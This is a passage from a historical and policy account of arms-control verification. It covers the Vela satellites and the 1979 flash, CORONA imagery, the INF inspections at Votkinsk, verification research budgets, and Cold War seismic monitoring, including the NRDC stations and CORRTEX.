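Here t is the time in seconds from the explosion to the later peak, and W is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton explosion reaches that peak after about 0.04 seconds and a 20-kiloton explosion after about 0.16 seconds.

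Scientists at US atmospheric tests already used a light sensor called a bhangmeter to record the flash. Sandia adapted it for the fourth pair of Vela satellites, launched in April 1967. The earlier satellites spun to stay stable, but the new ones used motor-driven wheels to keep their sensors pointed at the Earth. Until then, for the first three and a half years of the treaty, Vela mainly monitored outer space, where nobody is known to have broken the ban.

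France and China had not joined the treaty and were still testing in the atmosphere, so the United States could check the new sensors against real explosions. By 1984 the satellites had recorded data from about 40 events, according to *VELA* (1993), a retrospective in the journal *Acta Astronautica*.

According to Conner, the same instruments could also warn astronauts of solar flares and measure American explosions if the United States ever resumed atmospheric testing. The satellites also led to the discovery of gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, unexpected flashes from distant parts of the universe.

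### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979, two optical sensors on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash. The signal could have come from anywhere in an area about 3,000 miles (4,800 kilometres) across, covering parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans. The satellite was ten years old and more than two years past its design life.

A panel of scientists working for the CIA found in October that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) includes a record of that finding and a letter in which the physicist Richard Garwin offered to bet two to one on an explosion. The White House then appointed eight scientists, including Garwin and Panofsky, to examine the technical evidence. Jack Ruina, an engineer who had once run ARPA, led the group.

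Ruina's panel concentrated on a mismatch between the sensors. Both sensors should record the same pattern from a distant flash, and the ratio between their readings should match the calibration. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain that the ratio was wrong during the second pulse. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. Debris near the satellite could easily look brighter to one sensor than to the other.

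Frank Press, the president's science adviser, gave the panel's verdict as "probably not from a nuclear explosion" in a memo to the director of the CIA, *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press, 1980). He cited the mismatch, the lack of persuasive supporting evidence, and earlier Vela signals that had looked partly like explosions but had other causes. Air Force planes had found no radioactive debris, and a report of fallout in New Zealand's rain proved to be a false alarm. Garwin signed the panel's conclusions despite his earlier bet.

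Many intelligence officials and weapons scientists disagreed with the panel's report, which a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called a whitewash. The US Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound from the same day and traced it to the area around the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. According to a State Department memo, the laboratory had found signals unique to nuclear explosions at sea.

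The White House had a reason to prefer a natural explanation, because Israel was one of the suspects, possibly with South African help, and President Carter had brokered Israel's peace treaty with Egypt six months before. That motive does not make the technical arguments wrong, and the panel's critics have had to answer them. Wright and De Geer tried to, using newer research on dust in space and declassified documents. *The Vela Incident*, a Space.com article, reports their conclusions that the flash was consistent with a nuclear explosion and that the panel had never presented a model of its meteoroid theory.

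The later evidence makes a nuclear test the more likely explanation. Burr and Cohen also favour it, though they call the debate somewhat inconclusive. The naval laboratory's full report was still secret in 2016. US agencies had never reached a consensus on the case when former officials revisited it at a 2019 conference, which Cohen and Burr describe in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*.

The satellite raised an alarm, as its designers intended. But no other satellite recorded the flash, so its readings could not rule out a fault or a nearby object. Its sensors also could not locate the flash precisely enough to guide a search for debris. Even perfect readings would not have identified the state responsible. To make an accusation, a treaty party would have needed fallout, a matching sound or seismic record, or intelligence about a ship.

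### Sensors on navigation satellites

The government had already begun to move the mission to other satellites. From the 1970s, the Air Force put nuclear detectors on its Defense Support Program satellites, which mainly watched for missile launches. The detectors first flew on Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites in April 1980, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Cosmic custodians* (2022), and every later generation has carried them.

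GPS has about 30 satellites, so several can usually record the same event. Because their clocks are extremely accurate, analysts can locate an explosion from when its light or radio pulse reaches each satellite, much as seismologists locate an earthquake. A fault in one sensor also matters less when others have a clear view of the event.

Detection no longer requires paying for a dedicated spacecraft, but the detectors still take years to build. About 300 people at Los Alamos work on these satellite instruments. One of the laboratory's current payloads, SABRS, takes about four and a half years to build, test and deliver. By the time Los Alamos was assembling the fourth one, manufacturers had stopped making many of the electronic parts, so the laboratory had to start a new design. Work on the latest GPS detectors began more than ten years before their planned launch.

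Two departments share the cost. According to HigherGov's *NUDET Detection System*, a summary of federal budget documents, the Department of Energy provides the sensors and the Space Force handles acquisition and systems engineering. The data also support nuclear command and control, because commanders in a war would want to know where weapons had exploded. The United States would therefore have a reason to pay for the detectors even without a test ban.

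### CORONA's failures and photographs

CORONA satellites took photographs on film and sent the film back to Earth in a capsule, which an aircraft tried to catch as it came down by parachute. ARPA and the CIA jointly funded the programme. To hide its purpose, the government presented the early launches as a scientific project called Discoverer. The Atomic Energy Commission tested early versions of the Vela detectors on Discoverer satellites in 1961 and 1962.

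CORONA began badly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, the first attempt, in January 1959, ended when small rockets on the upper stage ignited too early. A test satellite without a camera reached orbit in February. In April, the next satellite dropped its capsule on the wrong side of the planet. Two more flights in June missed their orbits because the upper stage produced too little thrust.

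The first eight missions with cameras, starting in June 1959, brought back no pictures. On one the engines burned too long, on another the satellite tumbled, and on a third the capsule's parachute tore. The ninth, which the Air Force launched on 18 August 1960, returned the first film of Soviet territory from space. According to the CIA, that roll covered more of the country than all the flights of the agency's U-2 spy planes.

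CORONA survived eight failures in a row with the president's support, an urgent military question to answer, and secrecy that spared it from public ridicule. A civilian agency might have struggled to keep its budget through as many failures.

The programme ran until May 1972 and produced about 800,000 images. Later missions could stay in orbit for 19 days and photograph 8.4 million square nautical miles (29 million square kilometres), an area larger than the Soviet Union. Accounts differ on the number of flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 130 launches, while Fandom's wiki article *KH-4B Corona satellite* gives 144 satellites, of which 102 returned usable photographs. The higher number may include related satellites such as ARGON, a mapping system that used CORONA's organisation. ARGON flew 12 missions of its own, seven of them successful, according to *Corona Facts*, a government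 summary.

CORONA's cost is also uncertain. In fiscal year 1958 the Air Force spent $108.2 million (about $1.2 billion in 2024 prices) on the wider satellite programme from which CORONA grew, but much of that went to other projects. John McMahon, a former deputy director of the CIA, put CORONA's total cost at $850 million, unadjusted for inflation. If the government spent this fairly evenly from 1959 to 1972, it equals roughly $8 billion in 2024 prices, about four times what ARPA and its partners spent on seismology before 1970. McMahon's figure has no published breakdown by year, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

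The photographs showed where the Soviet Union was building missile sites and which missiles it was testing and deploying. This let American negotiators propose limits on things that a camera could count. SALT I froze the number of launchers because satellites could count missile silos, which are large, fixed and take many months to build, but could not count the missiles in a warehouse or the warheads on a missile. CORONA itself played little part in monitoring the treaty, because its last mission ended within days of the signing in May 1972. Newer satellites did the monitoring after SALT I took effect that October.

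### How the 1972 agreements protected satellites

The Soviet Union had long called satellite flights over another country's missile fields espionage, and either side could have tried to blind or destroy the other's satellites. Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the SALT I interim agreement on offensive weapons addressed this legal problem in almost identical language.

Each article has three parts. Each party agrees to use its national technical means in a way consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. It promises not to interfere with the other party's national technical means used this way. It also promises not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification, although it need not change its current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons.

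Under the last of these rules, a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue, but a government could not put a new roof over its missile silos to stop the other side from counting them. States could still argue about what counted as deliberate. The rule also covered only what was needed to verify the agreement, so a state could still hide weapons the agreement did not limit.

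The vague term let both governments protect their spy satellites without admitting that they flew them or revealing what the satellites could do. The United States publicly acknowledged its photographic satellites only in 1978, and CORONA stayed secret until February 1995. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a shared interest behind such rules, because a government that is keeping an agreement may want the other side to see accurate information.

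The protection lasts only as long as the treaty that contains it. Later US–Russian missile treaties repeated the promises, but the last of them, New START, has expired. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is still in force and bans interference with the means used to verify it.

### What share of a satellite belongs to arms control

Satellite work was the largest item in the Department of Energy's verification research budget in both of the years for which detailed figures are available:

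| Fiscal year | Satellite monitoring | Seismic research | Total budget | Satellite share of the total | Satellite line in 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $43.2 million | $11.0 million | $130.0 million | 33% | about $104 million |
| 1997 | $45.1 million | $11.6 million | $69.6 million | 65% | about $88 million |

Only the last column is adjusted for inflation. The 1990 figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment and the 1997 figures from the National Research Council. The rise in the satellite share from 33% to 65% is misleading, because the 1990 total included research for missile and chemical weapons treaties, while the 1997 total covered only the test ban. Within nuclear test monitoring alone, the satellite share rose from about 57% to 65%, even though the satellite budget fell by about 15% after inflation.

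These sums cover the Department of Energy's contribution, mainly the sensors, and exclude the military's spending on spacecraft, rockets and ground stations. They therefore do not show how much of a shared satellite's cost to charge to arms control, a question the Office of Technology Assessment left open in 1991.

The share of a spy satellite's cost attributed to arms control can vary widely with the method used to calculate it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government is buying a spy satellite for $500 million and could add treaty monitoring for another $20 million, while a separate satellite for the treaty alone would cost $300 million. Arms control's share could be counted as $20 million, the cost of adding the task, or as $300 million, the cost of doing it alone. Any figure in between is also defensible, and no accounting rule makes one of them correct.

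Vela resembled the separate satellite in this example, since the government built it mainly to monitor a test ban. The GPS detectors are more like the $20 million addition. Arms control added almost nothing to the cost of CORONA, because the government had bought the satellites before there was a missile treaty to verify.

The right way to count the cost of verification depends on the decision. A government that already owns spy satellites and is considering one more treaty should count the extra spending and the other targets its cameras would have to skip. But a state without satellites, or anyone planning to monitor a new kind of activity, would pay much closer to the full cost. Citing CORONA as proof that verification can be almost free would leave out the $850 million that intelligence agencies had already paid.

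### Commercial imagery

For decades only governments could take detailed pictures from orbit. In 1986 France began selling images from its state-funded SPOT satellite, which showed details down to about ten metres. A 1992 US law made it easier for private companies to get licences, and in 1999 an American company launched Ikonos, which could show objects about a metre across. Ikonos took sharper pictures than CORONA's best, which resolved about two metres, and was launched 39 years after the first CORONA film.

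Governments remained the most important customers. In 2010 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency awarded two companies contracts worth up to $7.3 billion over ten years, in nominal dollars. Farmers, insurers and mapping firms also buy images, but the companies that sell the sharpest ones have depended on intelligence budgets.

Companies now sell the kind of satellite imagery that only the superpowers once had. The International Atomic Energy Agency buys it to check what states declare about their nuclear sites and to prepare inspections. Private researchers use it to watch for new tunnels and buildings at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used images from the company Planet to find about 120 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. China had accepted no limit on silos, so the researchers were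 not verifying compliance with a treaty.

Commercial satellite images also partly solve the problem of using secret intelligence to accuse another country in public. A government can publish them without exposing its own satellites, and other states can buy images of the same place to check the accusation.

The cameras still have the limits that shaped SALT I. They can show a new silo or a truck outside a tunnel, but not how many warheads a missile carries or what a closed building contains. Access to commercial images is also uncertain. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's use of commercial images that the US had bought and shared through its own portal. A state that relies on such images for verification would need several suppliers, preferably in more than one country.

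## Inspection equipment for missile treaties: the rush of 1983 to 1991

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned missiles that could be carried on trucks and kept inside buildings, where satellites could not reliably count them. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles and to build no more. Checking compliance meant sending inspectors onto Soviet territory, and much of the equipment they needed did not exist when negotiations began.

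The inspectors had little experience to draw on. An agreement signed in Stockholm in 1986 allowed teams of four to observe large military exercises. The official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), counts only five such inspections in 1987, one of them American. The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the right to more than 340 inspections in its first year.

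### Equipment ordered during the negotiations

*Verification Technologies*, a 1991 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, traces the equipment to late 1983, when the Secretary of Defense's office asked Sandia to study perimeter and portal monitoring, which means fencing in a factory and checking what leaves through its gates. The INF talks broke off that year and resumed in 1985. Sandia did not focus on a particular design until late 1986, when the government asked it to build a full-scale demonstration within three months.

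The two governments signed the treaty in December 1987 but took another two years to agree on detailed inspection procedures. During those two years, Sandia led a 12-month effort to finish a neutron detector that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one.

Some outside research did start early. *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a November 1983 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, examined how inspectors could help verify a freeze on two types of shorter-range Soviet missile. The eventual treaty went much further, eliminating whole classes of missiles and stationing inspectors at a factory for up to 13 years.

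The government also had to create an organisation to carry out inspections. President Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988, and about 40 military officers and other staff arrived in early February. From 1 July, the agency had 60 days to send teams of ten to inspect 130 Soviet sites in three countries. It also had to escort Soviet inspectors around 31 American sites. The director of the FBI chose one of the agency's three deputy directors to handle counterintelligence.

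From this rush, Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *Arms Control* (1991) that a government should hire trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect. It would need money for this before ratification.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The most difficult site was a missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Both left the plant by rail in sealed canisters of similar size and weight, and their first stages looked alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an online chapter of the official history, gives the main differences. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, only 20 centimetres shorter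 than the SS-25's.

Up to 30 American inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. They weighed and measured any railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, and could then have it pulled by cable through an X-ray machine called CargoScan. Solid fuel and metal absorb more X-rays than empty space, so an image can show where a stage begins and ends without anyone opening the canister.

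The inspectors could also pick a missile at random eight times a year and look inside its opened canister. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and five were disguised SS-20s. Eight random openings would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one. If only one were disguised, the chance would be 10%. The openings could therefore deter a large violation, but the inspectors needed the other measurements to catch a small one.

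The first 24 inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988, but CargoScan was not in place until early 1990. Soviet officials worried that its images would reveal secrets of the SS-25. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), CargoScan was designed to distinguish the two missiles without disclosing details of the SS-25's rocket motors, but it still caused disputes.

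Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They used no imaging machine, and the Congressional Budget Office thought this was because they trusted visual inspection and wanted to save money. Their task was also easier, because the United States was not assembling a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one.

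American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I until that treaty expired in 2009, using the monitoring site set up under the INF Treaty.

### The neutron detector and the reflective tag

Inspectors also had to check missiles at former SS-20 bases. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Plutonium emits neutrons, many of which pass through a missile canister. Inspectors needed readings at several positions, because at any one position a strong source may produce as many neutrons as three weak ones. One compact source produces a single peak that weakens with distance, while three separate sources produce a broader or more uneven pattern. Inspectors could distinguish these patterns without the detailed energy readings that might reveal a warhead's design.

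START, the treaty on long-range missiles, presented a different problem because it would limit mobile missiles without banning them. An inspector who found one would not know whether it was part of the permitted total. The American solution was to tag every permitted missile. A single untagged missile would then prove a violation, and inspectors would not have to find and count all the others.

Sandia's reflective-particle tag, nicknamed "glitter paint", was clear acrylic plastic mixed with tiny reflective crystals. An inspector would paint it onto a part such as a rocket motor and harden it with ultraviolet light, fixing the crystals at random positions and angles. The inspector would then shine a light on the tag and record the pattern of reflections. On a later visit, another inspector would take a new reading and compare it with the first. A counterfeiter would have to reproduce the crystals'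 positions and angles closely enough to give the same pattern.

The tag was late partly because of policy. The United States had earlier wanted START to ban mobile missiles, which would have left none to tag. The United States was not ready to propose this tag and demonstrate it to Soviet officials until December 1989. Even then, researchers had worked mostly on the tag and its reader, and little on when and where inspectors should take readings. START, signed in July 1991, relied instead on serial numbers that each side put on its own missiles.

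### What the inspections cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of the INF Treaty to the United States in 1990, partly from experience of the first inspections. The sums below are in millions of dollars at 1990 prices:

| Activity | One-time cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the gate at Votkinsk | 45–50 | 10–20 |
| Hosting Soviet monitors at Magna | 105–110 | 20–30 |
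| Eliminating missiles and observing Soviet eliminations | 70–165 | – |
| Initial and closing inspections, both countries | 25–80 | – |
| Short-notice inspections, both countries | – | 2–12 |
| Research and development | 50–100 | – |
| Planning and management | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| Total, as rounded by the Congressional Budget Office | 300–520 | 35–75 |

In 2024 prices, the totals are roughly $720 million to $1.25 billion at the start and $85 million to $180 million a year. Setting up the American site for Soviet inspectors cost about twice as much as setting up the gate at Votkinsk. Most of the difference was the approximately $100 million that the United States reportedly spent to protect communications near Magna from eavesdropping.

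Most of the running costs at Votkinsk were for staff and flights. A new team of about 30 arrived roughly every three weeks, and each rotation cost $645,000 to $780,000 in staff and transport. Fifteen rotations a year would cost $9.7 million to $11.7 million, close to the bottom of the Congressional Budget Office's range. CargoScan cost about $40 million including its development, which is about the same as running the gate for two to four years.

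Private companies did much of this work. The Air Force hired Hughes to supply 25 of the 30 people at Votkinsk, according to *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union* (Los Angeles Times, June 1988). The contract was worth $1.6 million for the first two months and up to $24.1 million if extended to five years, unadjusted for inflation.

The total cost of the On-Site Inspection Agency is harder to establish. In 1988 planners expected the inspection and escort work to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, or roughly $320 million in 2024 prices. That is well above the annual costs in the table, but the early years carried most of the one-time costs. GAO found that agencies did not always record treaty spending separately and left out the salaries of full-time military staff. The Congressional Budget Office counted military time, at $250 per person per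 day, so its figures are a better guide to the full cost.

The agency's workload grew with later treaties. After the Soviet Union broke up, an agency fact sheet on the Federation of American Scientists website counted 452 INF inspections, in addition to the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. The agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan's encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Congressional Budget Office expected START to cost the United States $410 million to $1.83 billion at first and $100 million to $390 million a year afterwards, in 1990 dollars.

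These costs were small compared with those of the weapons. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988) put spending on the two main American missile programmes that the treaty would end at $6.05 billion through fiscal year 1987. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the treaty over its planned 13 years of inspections would cost $775 million to $1.55 billion at 1990 prices. It also expected START and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe to save at least $9 billion a year in defence spending.

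### The research budget in 1990

Research on verification went well beyond missile inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment published this breakdown for fiscal year 1990, in millions of dollars, unadjusted for inflation:

| Agency and purpose | Budget |
|---|---|
| **Department of Energy** | |
| Nuclear test monitoring, including satellites | 75.4 |
| Tags, demonstrations, chemical detection and similar work | 21.4 |
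| Radiation detection | 12.9 |
| Directed-energy weapons | 5.0 |
| Analysis and management | 15.3 |
| Total | 130.0 |
| **Defense Nuclear Agency** | |
| START | 17.1 |
| Chemical weapons, with Army money | 14.5 |
| Nuclear test yields | 2.7 |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 1.0 |
| Total | 35.3 |

The START budget line and the Department of Energy's lines for tags and radiation detection total $51.4 million, or about $125 million in 2024 prices. This is an upper limit on spending for missile inspection research, since some of the money went to detecting chemicals and to other treaties. Nuclear test monitoring, which governments had been funding for three decades, still received more.

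The budgets then rose quickly. The Defense Nuclear Agency's roughly tripled in 1991. The Department of Energy asked for 5% less for its verification and control technology in 1991, but Congress gave it 18% more, $30 million above the request. By then the INF Treaty had been in force for more than two years.

### Nobody in charge

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that American research on inspections was piecemeal and focused on the near term because no one was responsible for a long-term programme. The Department of Energy was supposed to fund basic research and development, while the Pentagon paid for testing. Several committees exchanged information but could not set a common research agenda. One of them met so rarely that some senior verification officials had never heard of it.

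The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was legally responsible for coordination, but its budget for outside research had fallen below $500,000 a year, so other agencies had little reason to follow its advice. When Congress requested a report on how well research was meeting arms control needs, the executive branch delivered a 24-page report nine months late.

The government had planned for three kinds of research: urgent work for needs within a year, adaptation of existing technology over one to three years, and long-term research over three to ten. A Pentagon working group admitted that it could not afford to look beyond the first two. Officials also wanted research to fit current policy, partly because studying how to verify a limit might weaken their argument that the limit was against American interests. This left them less prepared for changes in policy, such as the one on mobile missiles.

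There was also little analysis of how inspectors, satellites and devices would work together. In late 1989 the Department of Energy began such a study for the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It cost about $1 million and involved seven laboratories, which had still not delivered it some months after governments signed the treaty.

Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, showed why such analysis matters with a simplified example in which a cheating state must complete three stages to deploy a secret weapon. The state can choose between two methods at the first stage, with chances of 0.9 and 0.8 of avoiding detection, and between two at the second, with chances of 0.7 and 0.6. The chance at the third stage is 0.9. Its best route has a 57% chance of avoiding detection at all three stages (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567).

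An inspection agency might respond by developing a better sensor for the first method. But once the chance of avoiding detection fell below 0.8, the cheating state would switch to the other method, which would still give it a 50% chance overall (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504). Even a perfect sensor for the first method could not lower that chance further. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be expert guesses, but the calculation shows that money spent on a better device can achieve very little.

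### Evidence that the system worked

The Office of Technology Assessment weakened its own criticism by also reporting that the laboratories had apparently responded well to the INF Treaty's demands, thanks to their existing technical base and modest earlier investment by the Department of Energy. Sandia could finish a neutron detector in a year partly because the weapons laboratories already employed people who understood radiation measurement.

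More long-term research would not necessarily have helped. An official involved in designing the INF and START inspections complained that some laboratory studies "reinvent the wheel" or propose ideas that policymakers have already rejected for good reasons. Researchers complained that officials gave them vague requirements at short notice. Government working groups also studied inspection methods during the negotiations, and many of their proposals went into both treaties.

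This suggests that the laboratories needed steady funding for basic skills and earlier contact with the people who would negotiate over the equipment and use it. A larger programme without that contact might only have produced more unusable studies. The delays left inspectors without CargoScan for about a year and a half but did not stop the treaty from taking effect.

### Six ways to organise the research

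The Office of Technology Assessment ended its study with six organisational options:

- keep the existing arrangements, with Congress paying for some long-term research and asking for more detailed reports;
- improve coordination in small steps, for example by having one agency write a long-term plan and by reporting verification budgets more clearly;
- name a lead agency to propose a research agenda for the whole government;
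- send most of the research money through the lead agency, so that it could enforce the agenda;
- appoint a "czar" with a separate organisation and a budget in the low hundreds of millions of dollars;
- create a new arms control agency, or revive the old one, and make it responsible for research, negotiation and inspections.

No existing agency was an obvious leader. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had the legal mandate but lacked staff, money and influence. The Department of Energy had the laboratories and the largest budget, but it also made and tested nuclear warheads, which could conflict with arms control. The Defense Nuclear Agency concentrated on near-term testing. The On-Site Inspection Agency would use the equipment, but it was too busy with inspections to direct long-term research.

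A czar's influence might disappear when the president lost interest, and a powerful arms control agency might promote treaties at the expense of other security needs. The Office of Technology Assessment did not choose between the options, though it thought each seemed to offer some improvement over improvisation. It expected a plausible expansion of research to cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

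A year later, GAO's *Arms Control* (1992) found that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy were still setting their research priorities independently. Neither of the bodies meant to coordinate them had the money or authority to do so. GAO called for national verification requirements and a joint plan for allocating money to meet them. The Pentagon expected to need about $1.4 billion for five treaties in fiscal years 1991 to 1993, unadjusted for inflation.

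In 1998 the Pentagon merged the On-Site Inspection Agency with the successor to the Defense Nuclear Agency, putting the Pentagon's inspectors and research managers in one organisation. The Department of Energy's laboratories remained outside it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress had once expected to direct the research, became part of the State Department in 1999.

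## Joint experiments before a treaty: the Group of Scientific Experts and the 1988 tests

American laboratories developed missile inspection equipment in a hurry because inspectors would soon need it for a treaty. Seismologists in Geneva had much more time. From 1976 to 1996, government scientists from both sides of the Cold War designed and tested a worldwide network for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests, although for most of those years nobody was negotiating such a ban.

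### A technical mandate

In July 1973, seismologists met at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating body that later became the Conference on Disarmament. Rodolfo Console, who attended for Italy, describes what followed in a conference lecture, *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). By his account, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed the group in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

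The group had to specify a global network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data, and the centres to process it, including the centres' cost. Its early members included the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and six of its allies, India, Pakistan, Egypt and Japan. The conference also invited non-member countries such as Norway and Australia. Swedes chaired the group throughout, first Ulf Ericsson and then, from 1983, Dahlman.

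This mandate covered monitoring but not verification. The group could recommend instruments, data formats and procedures, but governments kept the authority to decide whether the network was good enough for a treaty and whether a particular event had been a nuclear test. Soviet and American scientists could therefore agree on how to measure a seismic wave without committing either country to a test ban.

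The group worked by consensus, but countries could describe their own research findings in appendices to its reports, which the other members did not have to endorse. Participating countries supplied the stations, data centres and staff, mostly from their existing research institutions. This kept the common costs low, but the group had to use whatever stations its members offered.

### The test of 1984

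The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed more than 50 stations and two levels of data. Level I data were short lists of measurements, such as a wave's arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Level II data were mainly waveforms, recordings of the ground motion, which a data centre would request only for events of special interest.

The distinction reflected the communications of the time. Stations sent their bulletins by telex, at about 80 bits per second. If a seismometer recorded 40 samples a second at 16 bits each, one minute of recording would contain 38,400 bits and take eight minutes to send. A list of measurements from the same minute might take a few seconds.

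To transmit its data, the group turned to the World Meteorological Organization, which already had a worldwide telecommunications system for weather reports. After trials in 1980 and 1981, the organisation approved regular use of the system for Level I data from December 1983. The group then ran its first large technical test from 15 October to 14 December 1984. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) reports that 75 stations in 37 countries sent data, and that experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington compiled lists of seismic events from the data.

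Participants' equipment varied widely. Some stations sent digital recordings to their national centre over a permanent link, while others posted paper records. The stations were very unevenly spread because their locations depended on which countries joined and what each offered. As a result, the test left out some branches of the weather network that a real monitoring system would need, and the centres processed fewer events than a complete network would have recorded. The group still considered the distribution adequate for testing procedures.

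A bigger limitation was that the test used only Level I data. An analyst in Stockholm who doubted a reading from another country had no routine way to check the recording behind it. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data as well, and in 1987 the group agreed to test this on a large scale.

### Private stations near the Soviet test site

On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and three around the Nevada Test Site. The US government had wanted seismic stations inside the Soviet Union since the 1950s. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the project was meant to convince sceptics that stations inside the country could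 verify a test ban.

American researchers set up the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. They first used portable surface instruments to measure background noise and choose permanent sites. Soviet crews then drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, away from surface noise. The borehole instruments could record vibrations of up to 100 cycles per second. High frequencies may help reveal small explosions, including muffled ones, but they fade quickly with distance, so the stations had to be fairly close to the source.

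NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the organisation's first-year cost at $2.4 million, or about $7 million in 2024 prices. This was about a sixth of ARPA's 1986 seismic research budget. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) lists the main donors as the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Ploughshares Fund, three other foundations and an anonymous donor.

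In September 1987 the American and Soviet scientists tested the stations by setting off three chemical explosions in the region. The stations were sensitive enough that one recording clearly shows a chemical explosion of about ten tonnes (0.01 kilotons) from 255 kilometres away. But monitoring a whole country is harder than recording a small explosion near a known test site. Seismologists disagreed about how far the results would apply elsewhere in the Soviet Union, and a mining explosion of the same size could produce a similar signal.

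Donors funded the project, but it had no official authority. Soviet seismologists needed visas to choose sites in Nevada, and NRDC reported that the Reagan administration would let them see the sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method of measuring yields. The Soviet side said these scientists were not the right delegation for that, so the Americans had to choose the sites without them.

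The project had political influence. NRDC credited it with helping persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 for a one-year halt to funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests, though Congress dropped the measure before it became law. Amramina and Pilipenko, in a Russian history of the project, go further and credit it with restarting stalled negotiations. That is hard to establish because Mikhail Gorbachev's government was becoming more open to inspection in several negotiations at once, and it approved the stations partly as a result.

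NRDC, which called itself an "honest broker", did not want to run a monitoring system permanently and said it was interested in handing the project over to the US government. Foundations could pay for six stations and act within weeks when officials would not, but had no power to make either country keep the stations open or accept the data as evidence.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The Reagan administration wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX because of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States had not ratified the treaty, but it and the Soviet Union both said they were observing its 150-kiloton limit. In 1987, however, the administration reported that several Soviet tests were a likely violation.

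Much of the disagreement came from the rock under the two test sites. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the colder, older rock beneath East Kazakhstan transmits it well. By the formula published in 1992 for East Kazakhstan, a 113-kiloton explosion there would have a magnitude of:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log 113 = 5.99

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the same magnitude would get:

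log Y = (5.99 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.56

This corresponds to a yield of about 360 kilotons. A legal Soviet test would therefore look like a gross violation unless the analyst corrected for the rock. US agencies made corrections, but experts disagreed about how large they should be.

Random error added to the difficulty. Of more than 200 Soviet explosions after the signing, about ten had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American explosions over the limit. One would expect this if both countries tested up to the limit without exceeding it, since about half of all measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would come out slightly high.

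### Each side measures the other's explosion

CORRTEX measures the explosion from close by, which avoids the problem of distant rock. Engineers drill a second hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb, roughly 50 feet (15 metres) away according to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*. They lower an electrical cable into the second hole and connect it to a recorder about the size of a suitcase.

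When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock, crushing and short-circuiting the cable from the point nearest the bomb. The recorder repeatedly measures the length of cable still intact, which shows how far the shock wave has travelled. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, explains that a larger explosion produces a faster initial shock wave.

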